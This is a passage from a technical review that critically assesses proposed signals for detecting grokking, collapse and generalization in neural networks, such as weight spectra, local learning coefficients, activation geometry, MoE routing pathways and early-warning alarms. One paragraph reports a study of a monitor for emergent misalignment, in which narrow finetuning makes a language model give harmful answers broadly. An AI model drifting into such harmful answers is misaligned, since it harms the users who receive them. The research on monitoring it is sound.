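| Collapse | 10,000,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

In 2025, Prakash and Martin claimed that alpha "alone" distinguished all three phases. The weight norm and three other measures changed as the network memorized and then generalized, but did not clearly indicate the collapse. One of these, the share of inactive neurons, kept rising, so a high reading could mean the network was about to generalize or had begun to fail.

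The 2026 paper weakens the claim. It treats alpha as only a secondary signal, and alpha fell below 2 just after held-out accuracy dropped, although parts of the paper still call it an early warning. On modular addition, Prakash and Martin found the power law hard to fit, and alpha rose during the collapse, to about 3.1 in one layer. Even on MNIST, alpha averaged 2.9 at peak accuracy, not the ideal value of 2, so a value near 3 cannot by itself distinguish peak performance from collapse.

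Their primary signal is now what they call a correlation trap. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix at random, which destroys any pattern in how the entries are arranged. If the entries have variance $v$ and the matrix has $N$ rows and $M$ columns, the eigenvalues of a large shuffled matrix should not exceed

$$\mu_+ = v\left(1 + \sqrt{M/N}\right)^2$$

For the second layer, which has 200 rows and 200 columns, the limit is four times the variance. An eigenvalue far above this limit is a trap. Shuffling the weights doesn't remove it, so it must come from a few abnormally large weights, not from their arrangement. In the MNIST network, Prakash and Martin found no traps at the end of the memorizing phase or at peak accuracy. After the collapse, they found an average of 7.5 in the first layer and one in the second. Traps also appeared in the modular addition network when its accuracy collapsed.

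The evidence for both signals comes from one team. Charles Martin, who coauthored both papers, created WeightWatcher and works at Calculation Consulting. No independent group seems to have published a replication of the collapse or of alpha's ability to detect it.

For detecting hidden learning, the earlier part of the curve matters more than the collapse. Prakash and Martin report that alpha fell sharply during grokking on MNIST, not before it. The network grokked both with and without weight decay, so comparing the two cases doesn't give a false alarm rate. Traps would be more useful as a warning that a very long run has started to do damage, though the collapse on MNIST came after about a million steps and Gwern imagines runs of thousands.

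The fixed scale is also doubtful for large models. Prakash and Martin found an unusual number of layers with an alpha below 2 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and suggest that these layers may hurt performance unpredictably. But TTT-Discover used gpt-oss-120b to set new records on open problems. Someone who started Gwern's loop from this model would see many layers in the supposedly harmful range below 2 before the first update.

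### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how flat the loss is around a solution. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings give the same function. Take all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's own. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ that these settings fill:

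$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The constant $c$ and the whole number $m$ matter less.

An example with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates what $\lambda$ measures. If the loss is $a^2 + b^2$, the settings within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum fill a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is $a^2$ and $b$ has no effect, they fill a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2, and a direction with no effect adds nothing. The one-neuron network described earlier, which computes $abx$, has the same coefficient at (4, 1) as at (2, 2), although the norms differ, because at both points the weights can change along a curve of equivalent settings.

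The theory also gives a reason to expect a link with generalization. Suppose a Bayesian learner weighs two regions of weight settings after seeing $n$ examples. It prefers the region with the lower value of

$$n L + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the average training loss. If both solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ wins. During a plateau, the training loss cannot distinguish a memorized solution from a general one, but the coefficient might. Barez and colleagues note that it can indeed differ between models with similar training losses.

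Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning on a growing dataset, which differs from gradient descent on a fixed one. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. As they read it, the theory can be used to determine which solution is preferable, but not when training will reach it.

### Estimating it by sampling

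Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with thousands of weights. The standard estimate, introduced by Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explores the neighborhood at random instead. Starting from the trained weights $\theta^*$, a sampler takes many small steps. Each step combines a move down the gradient of the training loss, some random noise and a pull back toward $\theta^*$. After an initial stretch that one discards, the average loss along the path gives the estimate:

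$$\hat\lambda = b\,\big(\bar L - L(\theta^*)\big)$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average loss of the sampled weights, and $b$ sets how strongly the sampler is pulled toward low loss relative to its random movement. If $b$ is 30 and the loss rises from 0.02 at the solution to an average of 0.52 around it, the estimate is 15. In a flat neighborhood, the loss rises little, so the estimate is small. For an ordinary bowl-shaped loss with $d$ directions, the average rise is $d/(2b)$, so the formula correctly gives $d/2$.

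### How well it tracks test loss

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Stan van Wingerden, a developer of the main software for this estimate, described a small test. He used only the training data to estimate the coefficient throughout the training of a small network that grokked. The estimate closely followed the test loss, which makes it attractive when no held-out examples are available.

A commenter asked whether simpler measures, such as the weight norm or the average log-probability of the training answers, would have worked as well. Someone replied with a description of a few further runs and said that many measures might work, because so little happens when such a small model trains.

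Cullen and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale, with 100 runs of a two-layer network on addition modulo 53. On average, the coefficient rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy barely changed and held-out accuracy rose sharply. The coefficient's curve again resembled that of the held-out loss. They also computed a simpler measure of flatness, the sum of the curvatures of the loss in all directions. Both measures peaked before held-out accuracy jumped, and they moved together until grokking was over. After that, the coefficient kept falling while the summed curvature rose. The simpler measure therefore contained much the same information during the period that matters for detection.

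The theory in the same paper doesn't establish that the coefficient must fall. For a network with $K$ hidden units learning addition modulo $p$, it gives

$$\lambda_{\text{mem}} \leq \tfrac{1}{2}pK \qquad\qquad \lambda_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$$

The value for the general solution is almost three times the upper limit for the memorized one. The two are not strictly comparable, because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen, and the general solution's value drops if the network uses only some of its units. The evidence that the coefficient falls comes from the experiments rather than from these values. Cullen and colleagues also confirmed that a finished network's coefficient grows in proportion to its width, although networks of every width they tried generalized. A reading is therefore meaningful only when compared with others from the same network.

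Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. He tested whether a quantity that combines the training loss and the coefficient could explain how long grokking took. The relationship went in the predicted direction but was weak. He did not compute the coefficient for the 332 networks that didn't grok, so the study can't show how often a falling coefficient is a false alarm. In a side experiment on fitting waves, a wide network that memorized had a lower coefficient than a simple model that generalized. The two models had different designs, but the result shows that a flatter solution does not always generalize better.

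### How far the reading depends on the sampler

Computing the estimate requires choosing the sampler's step size, the number of steps, the value of $b$ and the strength $\gamma$ of the pull toward the starting point. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that $\gamma$ has to let the sampler move far enough to cover the region around the solution, but not so far that it enters the region around another one.

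A short calculation shows how much this choice can matter. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, a sampler with small steps adds

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{b h}{b h + \gamma}$$

to the estimate, when the true contribution is 1/2. Take $b = 30$ and a fairly flat direction with a curvature of 0.1. The contribution is 0.50 if $\gamma$ is 0.01, 0.38 if it is 1 and 0.19 if it is 5. All three values of $\gamma$ occur in published work. The same network can thus receive estimates that differ by a factor of more than two, and the error is largest in the flattest directions, which are the ones the coefficient is supposed to detect.

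Lakkapragada used a $\gamma$ of 5 for his grokking runs and 1 elsewhere. He tuned the step size in each experiment to keep the sampler stable, using values from 0.00001 to 0.003. For polynomials of degree $d$, he expected a coefficient of $d/2$ but measured less. He suggests that limiting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials equivalent. But two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval, so at least for the lower degrees, the sampler more likely treated some nearly flat directions as flat.

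Some evidence suggests that the method works when the settings suit the network. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that the fast sampler agreed with a slower standard method on a small network, though it acknowledges that the fast sampler is not guaranteed to be right on average. Researchers can also check their settings before relying on them. For *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), the researchers tried a range of settings, then ran eight separate samplers for 4,000 steps each at every checkpoint and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each.

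Bad settings sometimes cause obvious failures, as when Lau and colleagues lost some experiments because the sampler "blew up". But *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that when the steps are too large, the standard sampler may give plausible but inaccurate readings without clear signs of trouble. An alternative that adjusts the step for each weight gave steadier curves over a wider range of step sizes, and it failed visibly when the steps were too large.

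Gwern's loop would make these problems worse. The model keeps changing, so settings that suit it at step 100 may not suit it at step 3,000. If the checkpoint is not at a minimum of the loss, the sampler can find nearby weights with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative even though the true coefficient cannot be. In the toy experiments, researchers could check the settings by comparing the curve with the test loss, but that is impossible here. A falling coefficient might also mean only that the model had found a simpler way to reproduce the problem's text.

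## Measures computed from internal activations

An activation is a number that a network computes while turning an input into logits. Unlike weights, activations change with the input, so they can show which inputs the network processes similarly. In the addition network, 100 + 50 and 30 + 7 both give 37. A network that has only memorized its training sums need not produce similar activations for the two, but a network that adds should do so by its last hidden layer. An observer could notice this similarity without knowing anything about rotations.

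Chou and colleagues point out that weights can change without changing what the network computes, as in the one-neuron network described earlier, and this can conceal such structure. Activations have a milder form of this problem, since that neuron's activation for an input of 1 is 4 with weights (4, 1) and 2 with weights (2, 2). Several of the measures below avoid it by comparing activations with each other, so doubling every activation doesn't change the result. But activations exist only for particular inputs, and some measures need thousands of inputs or the correct answer for each input.

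### Two early measures that need no labels

In 2024, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk introduced local complexity, which describes how often a network's function bends near its data. Many networks consist of neurons that output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear in patches. For example, the function

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, x - 1)$$

has a slope of 0 below $x = 0$, a slope of 1 between 0 and 1, and a slope of 2 above 1, which makes three linear regions. Local complexity is the density of these regions around a data point. A small neighborhood of 0.5 lies within one region, while a small neighborhood of 1 touches two.

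Chou and colleagues report that local complexity falls, rises and falls again in the grokking experiments where Humayun's group measured it. A falling value can therefore belong to either the early or the late decline, and an observer needs to have seen the rise between them to tell which. The measure's settings also need tuning for each architecture. Because it counts linear regions, the measure applies only to piecewise linear networks. Many transformers, including the one Chou and colleagues trained on sparse parity, use smooth activation functions and have no such regions.

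Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, also in 2024, used O-information, which describes how a group of neurons shares information. For $n$ neurons it is

$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(X) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[H(X_i) - H(X_{-i})\big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits, $X$ is the whole group, $X_i$ is one neuron and $X_{-i}$ is the group without it. Take three neurons that are each either on or off. If all three copy the same coin flip, $\Omega$ is +1, because they repeat the same information. Now suppose the first two follow separate coin flips and the third is on only when they differ. Then $\Omega$ is −1. Any two of these neurons look unrelated, although together they determine the third. Sparse parity has the same structure, and a measure that compared neurons only in pairs would miss it.

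Clauw's group used O-information to identify phases of training that matched the behavior of the training and held-out losses. Computing O-information requires no labels, but estimating the entropy takes many inputs, because even 20 on-off neurons have more than a million joint states. Chou and colleagues accept that both measures can detect grokking, but object that neither comes with a theory of why generalization is delayed. Without such a theory, it is hard to predict how either measure would behave on an unfamiliar task.

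### How cleanly the classes separate

More recent measures use the correct answers. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, groups inputs into classes that share an answer, such as all the sums that equal 37, and scores how far apart the classes are compared with how spread out each one is. The name stands for inter/intra-class distance ratio. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, $S_c$ is the set of held-out inputs in class $c$, $\mu_c$ is their average activation and $C$ is the number of classes, then

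$$\text{Inter} = \frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}}\sum_{c<c'}\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2 \qquad \text{Intra} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{x\in S_c}\lVert\phi(x)-\mu_c\rVert^2$$

and ILDR is the first divided by the second, leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose there are two classes and one activation. If the first class has values 0 and 2 and the second has 4 and 6, the averages are 4 apart, each class has a spread of 1, and ILDR is 16. If the second class has values 1 and 3 instead, ILDR is 1.

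Golwala trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and on the shuffling of five objects, and measured ILDR every 100 steps. The alarm triggered when ILDR reached 2.5 times its baseline value at step 3,000. Golwala counted a network as having grokked once its held-out accuracy passed 95%.

| Task | Alarm (step) | 95% accuracy (step) | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, average of 8 runs | 4,150 | 5,100 | 950 |
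| Addition | 4,000 | 4,400 | 400 |
| Division | 6,200 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| Shuffles of five objects | 5,400 | 20,200 | 14,800 |
| Multiplication, 20% of the table for training | 12,400 | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| Multiplication, 40% for training | 3,500 | 3,000 | −500 |
| Multiplication, 50% for training | 3,100 | 3,100 | 0 |

In all eight multiplication runs, the ILDR alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before 95% accuracy. An alarm based on a falling weight norm came an average of 450 steps after it. Each of the other rows covers a single run. The longest lead, on the shuffles, is not specific to ILDR, because the weight-norm alarm came 12,600 steps before 95% accuracy in the same run.

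These leads are less useful than they look, because ILDR needs held-out examples with known answers, and anyone who has those can measure held-out accuracy directly. In another experiment, Golwala checked held-out accuracy 200 steps after the alarm. It was between 7 and 37% in four of five runs and 99% in the fifth. Random guessing scores about 1%, so accuracy had already visibly improved, and part of the lead comes from counting up to the point where accuracy reaches 95%.

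The zero and negative leads are also hard to interpret. Those two networks reached 95% accuracy at steps 3,000 and 3,100, and the baseline reading came at step 3,000, so even a perfect measure could not have given more than 100 steps of warning. The leads are therefore weak evidence for Golwala's suggestion that, with more training data, the activations reorganize at about the same time as accuracy improves.

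Golwala also changed the training settings when the alarm went off. Cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed grokking from about step 5,600 to about step 16,300, on average over three runs. Cutting the step size to a tenth prevented grokking within the 20,000 steps allowed in two of three runs. Golwala considers this suggestive evidence that ILDR reflects a condition underlying generalization. However, the same changes might have delayed grokking just as much if made at another time, which Golwala did not test. Golwala also did not test the alarm on runs that would never generalize, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

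### Encoder and readout

Well-separated activations do not guarantee correct answers, because the final layer may use them badly. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues therefore divide a network into two parts:

$$f(x) = W\,\phi(x)$$

The encoder $\phi$ is everything up to the last hidden layer, and it turns the input into a list of activations. The readout $W$ is the final matrix, which turns those activations into logits. In a language model, it does this at each position, producing a logit for every possible next token.

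Their main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension. They project the activations of two classes onto randomly chosen directions and check whether a flat boundary can still separate the classes. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of directions at which the classes can be separated at least half the time. A lower value means the classes stay separate in many different projections, so even a poorly chosen readout has a good chance of telling them apart.

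The critical dimension can differ even when the best possible readout is equally accurate. For example, if two classes have centers 4 units apart and each has a standard deviation of 1 along the line between the centers, the best boundary classifies 98% of examples correctly, however widely the classes spread sideways. When the examples are projected onto a line at 45° to the line between the centers, the best achievable accuracy is still 98% if the sideways standard deviation is 0.1, but falls to 58% if it is 10. The critical dimension is higher in the second case.

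A second measure is the linear probe, a new readout fitted to the training examples. It resembles the refit test of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, but here the fit uses strong weight decay.

A third measure checks whether examples with the same answer have similar activations. With two classes, let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if examples $i$ and $j$ share an answer and −1 if they do not. The alignment is

$$A = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,Y_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}Y_{ij}^2}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad K_{ij} = \phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)$$

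The alignment is 1 if the activation is 1 for every example of one class and −1 for every example of the other. Chou and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, the numerator determines how fast a new readout's loss would initially fall. They compute the alignment separately for training and held-out examples. When it is higher for the training examples, the readout can more easily fit those examples than learn a rule that also covers the held-out ones.

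### What the two parts do during grokking

Chou and colleagues applied these measures to a simple layered network and a transformer on each of their three toy tasks, with three runs of each network per task. They placed onset very early, when held-out accuracy reached 5% of its final value. For sparse parity, where guessing already scores 50%, they used 60% accuracy instead. Any change before onset therefore comes before most observers would notice an improvement, whereas much of the lead in Golwala's experiments came after improvement was already noticeable.

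Part of the encoder's gradual improvement, measured by the fall in its critical dimension, came before grokking began. On training examples, about 20 to 80% of the total fall came before then, depending on the task and the network. On held-out examples, 5 to 50% did. This counts against a strict version of an earlier theory, in which the encoder hardly changes until grokking begins. But the percentages include the period when the network was still fitting its training data, so they overstate how much of the fall someone would see during the plateau.

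The readout changed faster and favored the training examples. The alignment gap between training and held-out examples was typically largest during the plateau, and in the simple network trained on shuffles, the gap shrank to zero as grokking finished. On this account, the network gets held-out examples wrong during the plateau because its readout fits the training examples before the encoder's activations are good enough to support a general rule.

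In most of the experiments, the measures of the encoder rose and fell together on training and held-out examples, with a correlation close to 1, even though the corresponding loss and accuracy curves often moved in opposite directions. An observer without held-out data might therefore learn about the encoder from training examples alone. However, the agreement weakened during grokking, when the observer would most want to rely on it.

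The comparison runs do not show whether these measures can distinguish a network that is still learning from one that is stuck. In those runs, Chou and colleagues changed the training settings so that networks generalized without a long delay, and the alignment gap was much smaller. The gap can therefore distinguish delayed generalization from prompt generalization, but it might also be large in a network that memorized its training data and never improved.

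Findings about the finer geometry are also hard to generalize from one network to another. During training, each class came to occupy a smaller region with fewer dimensions in both the simple networks and the transformers. But the directions of the class centers became more similar in the simple networks and less similar in the transformers, even on the same task.

### An MNIST network whose encoder got worse

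Chou and colleagues also re-examined a case of grokking on MNIST handwritten digits that Liu, Michaud and Tegmark reported in 2022. The network trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images, starting from weights several times larger than usual. Chou and colleagues reproduced the result with initial weights six times the normal size. The network fitted the training images quickly, and its held-out accuracy rose much later, to around 80%. They note that a support vector machine, a much older method, easily reaches nearly 98% on MNIST, although scores that high usually come from training on the full set.

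Before the rise, this network's linear probe accuracy fell and its critical dimension increased, so the encoder's activations became less useful for recognizing digits rather than gradually improving. The gap between training and held-out accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which indicates that the network's readout had overfitted the training images. Chou and colleagues attribute the late improvement to a badly adjusted readout on top of a deteriorating encoder, and they call this spurious grokking.

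With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay and both warning signs disappeared. This supports the paper's claim that the unusual training setup produced the effect, but it does not show which part of the setup was responsible, because the number of images, the size of the initial weights and the length of training all changed at once.

Whether "spurious" is the right word depends on the question. The held-out accuracy did rise late, so the network meets the usual definition of grokking. But someone who watched the encoder for signs of progress would have seen it getting worse and might have stopped a run that was about to improve, which is a different kind of detection error from a false alarm. The same test would be worth applying to the collapse that Prakash and Martin studied, which also occurred in a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images.

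A similar analysis worked on a larger image network trained with some labels deliberately wrong. The network's held-out accuracy rose, fell and rose again. The probe was more accurate than the network itself when measured against the correct labels. When none of the labels were wrong, the probe lost this advantage and the network's accuracy no longer fell partway. The probe can therefore find useful information in an encoder on tasks other than arithmetic, but only if someone knows the correct labels.

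### Pathways through a language model

The main evidence at the scale of a language model comes from *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025), which studies OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters. Each of its 16 layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A text's pathway is the sequence of experts it uses from layer to layer. Li and colleagues expected related texts to share more of their pathways as the model went from memorizing examples separately to using general methods.

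The study used ten checkpoints, spread evenly from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000 of the model's original training. For each of four domains (mathematics, code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry), it used 10,000 samples of the training text and a benchmark on the same subject. Each checkpoint received some light training in following instructions before the benchmark tests.

The first measure, pathway distance, is the average number of edits needed to turn one text's list of experts into another's, taken over many pairs of texts. To make a text's list, one ranks the experts in each layer by how much of the text the router sent to them, keeps the top experts until they account for 70% of the total, and joins the lists from all the layers. An edit is an insertion, deletion or substitution. If each expert counts as one symbol, turning the list 3, 1, 5 into 3, 5, 8 takes two edits, deleting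 the 1 and adding the 8.

The second measure, pathway consistency, compares neighboring layers for a single text. The router stores a list of numbers $v_\ell^k$ for each expert $k$ in layer $\ell$ and gives that expert a weight $g_\ell^k$. The text's position in the layer is the weighted sum

$$e_\ell = \sum_k g_\ell^k\,v_\ell^k$$

and the measure averages the cosine similarity between $e_\ell$ and $e_{\ell+1}$ over all neighboring layers, after dividing by the largest similarity. The printed formula subtracts this average from 1, which would give smoother pathways a lower score, but the reported results treat a higher score as smoother.

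At the first checkpoint, the model routed most texts in nearly the same way, so pathway distance was low. The distance rose as the model learned to treat texts differently. After the loss on the texts had leveled off, the distance fell within each domain while consistency increased. It fell most in the early layers and increased in the last layer. The table gives the correlation of each measure with benchmark accuracy.

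| Domain | Pathway distance | Pathway consistency | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Code | −0.93 | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Commonsense | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 | −0.58 |
| Organic chemistry | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.33 |

Both pathway measures followed accuracy much more closely than either loss did, without using the answers to any benchmark question. This is encouraging, but each correlation is computed from very few checkpoints. Li and colleagues included only checkpoints after accuracy began its sustained rise, and the rank correlations they report are consistent with about four to six checkpoints per domain. Any two quantities that rise steadily over so few points will correlate strongly. For example, the numbers 1 to 5 and their squares have a correlation of 0.98. The number of training steps might have predicted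 accuracy almost as well, but Li and colleagues compared their measures only with losses.

Because the analysis leaves out the earlier checkpoints, these correlations also cannot show whether pathways change before accuracy rises, which someone watching a plateau would need to know. They show only that pathways changed while accuracy was rising.

### Whether OLMoE grokked

Whether OLMoE grokked in the sense used for small networks is also debatable. Li and colleagues counted a text as memorized once its loss fell below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its value at the final checkpoint. *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), the later conference version, tested thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0 for the chemistry texts. A loss of 2.0 means the model gave the right token an average probability of only about 14%. The addition networks, by contrast, got every training example right.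 OLMoE also saw most of its training text only once, so a text could count as memorized before the model had trained on it.

This definition requires the final checkpoint, which does not exist until training ends. A developer could instead use a rule based on recent checkpoints, but the published results do not include a test of such a rule.

The evidence for a delay comes from matching groups of training texts with benchmark questions on similar subjects. In mathematics, the delay between memorizing a group and consistently answering the matching questions correctly ranged from 120,000 to 485,000 steps, and was longer for texts the model memorized later. The matching relies on similar wording and meaning, so it does not show that learning those texts eventually produced the correct answers.

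Li and colleagues checked whether the router had changed its behavior for all texts at once. The distance between mathematics texts and code rose and fell without a clear trend, which suggests that the fall within each domain was not a general effect. But those fluctuations spanned roughly 30 edits, about as much as the changes within mathematics, so a small fall over a few checkpoints could be hard to tell from noise. How evenly the router spread work explained only about 6% of the variation in distance.

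They also trained a much smaller mixture-of-experts model, with 55 million parameters, and found the same changes after its loss had leveled off. The pathway measures again correlated with accuracy, at 0.81 or more in magnitude on four commonsense benchmarks. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to OLMoE, though the second test also used only ten checkpoints. A theorem in the paper links simpler routing to better generalization, but it assumes that the router stays fixed during training, and the router changed in the experiments.

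### What each measure requires

| Measure | Correct answers | Inputs | Type of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local complexity | No | One or more | Linear in patches |
| O-information | No | Many | Any |
| ILDR | Yes | Several held-out examples per class | Any with a last hidden layer |
| Critical dimension | Yes | Several per class (30 in the experiments) | Any with a linear readout |
| Linear probe | Yes | A training set and a held-out set | Any with a linear readout |
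| Alignment | Yes | Several per class, in training and held-out sets | Any with a linear readout |
| Pathway distance | No | Many related texts | Mixture of experts |
| Pathway consistency | No | One or more | Mixture of experts |

In Gwern's loop, the next token of the problem's text could serve as the correct answer for measures that need labels, but those measures would then show only how well the activations predict text the model has already memorized.

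Pathway consistency is the most practical of these measures for a single problem because it needs only one text and no answer. It is defined only for mixture-of-experts models, and Li and colleagues leave "virtual pathways" in other models to future work. TTT-Discover trained one such mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-120b, on open problems. Those problems have graded scores, so researchers could record pathway consistency during a similar run and check whether it changes before the scores improve.

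## Early-warning signals and their false alarms

Most of the measures described so far are computed from a single checkpoint. Researchers have also looked for signs of approaching generalization over the course of training, such as oscillations in the loss or a change in how the network responds to successive updates. An alarm based on such a signal has to go off before the network generalizes and not go off in networks that never will.

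### Prediction compared with hindsight

Someone who plots a measure after training already knows which networks grokked and when, so they can pick a measure and threshold that make the rise come before grokking. They can't do this during a live run, when they have only the readings so far. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sets out scoring rules that reflect this difference. The forecaster sees only past readings and may raise one alarm per run. An alarm after the event earns no lead time, and failing to raise one before an event counts as a miss. The test must also include runs in which the event never happens.

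Mehendale and Chopra describe a promising measure that fails such a test. They set an alarm to go off when a measure rose three standard deviations above its average over an opening stretch of training. In their network with one hidden layer, a score for how closely the weights resemble pure waves triggered the alarm before onset in all 15 runs, with a median lead of 10,000 steps. But the alarm almost always went off at the first reading after the opening stretch, and lengthening that stretch from 2,500 to 10,000 steps cut the lead to 2,500 steps. The alarm also went off in all five networks trained on random answers, where there was nothing general to learn.

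Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measure, opening stretch and threshold on this network. Only one, the size of the gradient with an opening stretch of 5,000 steps, was early in every run and gave no false alarms. With a stretch of 2,500 steps, the same measure gave false alarms in all five random-answer runs. The one success could be luck. A rule that gives a false alarm in 40% of random-answer runs has about an 8% chance of giving none in five runs, so about five of 63 such rules would appear to have no false alarms. Mehendale and Chopra call the result exploratory.

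An alarm can also be useful for detecting a change but give almost no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a language model give harmful answers more broadly. In 24 runs, both the observed rate of such answers and the monitor's prediction of it passed 6%. The prediction passed 6% before the observed rate in four of these runs, after it in four, and at the same step in the other 16.

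Attempts to predict grokking from the path of training go back at least to *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of step size and weight decay. For each combination, they compared how strongly the training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps with held-out accuracy at step 10,000. Maps of the two quantities looked similar, but a visual comparison does not give a false alarm rate. They also point out that nobody can train a network forever to confirm that it will never grok, so they stopped waiting 1,000 steps after networks with the same amount of data would normally have generalized.

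### Whether the order of two updates matters

Suppose a network takes one training step on a batch of examples A and then one on a batch B. If the slope of the loss is the same everywhere nearby, taking the steps in the opposite order leads to the same weights. If the slope changes from place to place, the order can matter. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses the size of this difference, called the commutator defect, as a warning of grokking:

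$$D = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\;\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

Here $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the weights after the two steps in each order, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches at the starting point, and $\eta$ is the step size. Each measurement takes four gradient calculations, and Xu uses the median over five random pairs of batches. The calculation needs only training examples, so someone running Gwern's loop could apply it to two pieces of the problem's text.

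For example, take a single weight $w$, with a loss of $w^2/2$ on batch A and $(w-1)^2/2$ on batch B, and a step size of 0.1. From $w = 3$, stepping on A first and then B leads to 2.53, and the reverse order leads to 2.52. The first steps in the two orders have lengths 0.3 and 0.2, so the defect is 0.01/0.06, or 0.17. From $w = 1.2$, the two orders lead to 1.072 and 1.062. The difference is still 0.01, but the first steps are only 0.12 and 0.02 long, so the defect is 4.2, which is 25 times higher even though the curvature is the same everywhere. The defect can therefore rise just because the gradients have shrunk, which usually happens once a network has fitted its training data, whether or not it later generalizes. The effect may be weaker in real networks, because with the usual loss the curvature tends to shrink too.

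Xu tested the defect on two tasks outside arithmetic. In SCAN, a network learns to translate commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions, and it trained on 2,048 of about 14,000 examples. In the Dyck task, a network trained on only 50 strings of 24 parentheses to output, after each parenthesis, how many are still open. The alarm went off when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its starting level, which was the median of the first three readings. Xu counted a network as having grokked when its held-out accuracy was at least 98% for three checks in a row.

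On SCAN, 12 of 13 networks grokked. The alarm went off 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking in 11 of them and never went off in the twelfth. On Dyck, 15 of 16 networks grokked, and the listed lead times range from 200 to 65,000 steps. In the runs that were slowest to grok, the alarm went off within the first 5% of the time it took to grok.

These leads depend heavily on what counts as the finish. Xu also gives leads measured to the first time held-out accuracy reached 95%, for three seeds on each task:

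| Task | Average lead to 95% accuracy | Average lead to sustained 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 800 steps | 4,733 steps |
| SCAN | 2,033 steps | 5,767 steps |

In one Dyck run with a large step size, the alarm went off at step 900, when accuracy first passed 98%. Accuracy then fluctuated until step 11,900, so the run counts as having a lead of 11,000 steps. Golwala's leads for ILDR had a similar weakness.

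Long leads are also easy to get when alarms aren't penalized for going off too soon. An alarm set to go off at step 1,000 in every run would have preceded grokking in all 12 SCAN runs and all 15 Dyck runs that grokked. Xu emphasizes that on SCAN the lead grows faster than the time to grokking, roughly as that time to the power of 1.18. On the same 11 runs, the fixed alarm's leads give a power of about 1.2, because any alarm that goes off early leaves most of a slow run as lead time. The defect may well contain more information than a fixed alarm, but showing this would require testing it on networks that fail to grok.

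Xu trained six such networks without weight decay and reports no false positives, but that figure counts how many of the six grokked, not how many set off the alarm. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) gives more useful evidence from arithmetic modulo 97. Networks trained on two formulas, $a^2+ab+b^2$ and $a^3+ab$, never grokked, yet their defect rose to 30 to 50 times its starting level, far beyond the tenfold mark. In networks trained on the four operations that were grokked, it rose at least 513-fold.

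In hindsight, a threshold of 100 times the starting level would separate the two groups perfectly, but separating them during training is harder because their curves overlap before grokking. A higher threshold would also give less warning and might not suit other settings, since the peak defect fell from about 10,000 at the smallest step sizes to between 20 and 60 at the largest. Xu concludes that a rising defect is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. In 27 arithmetic runs, artificially raising the defect by periodically pushing the weights in the direction associated with it did not speed up grokking. Similar interventions did speed it up on Dyck and, when mild, on SCAN.

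### Earlier alarms and more mistakes

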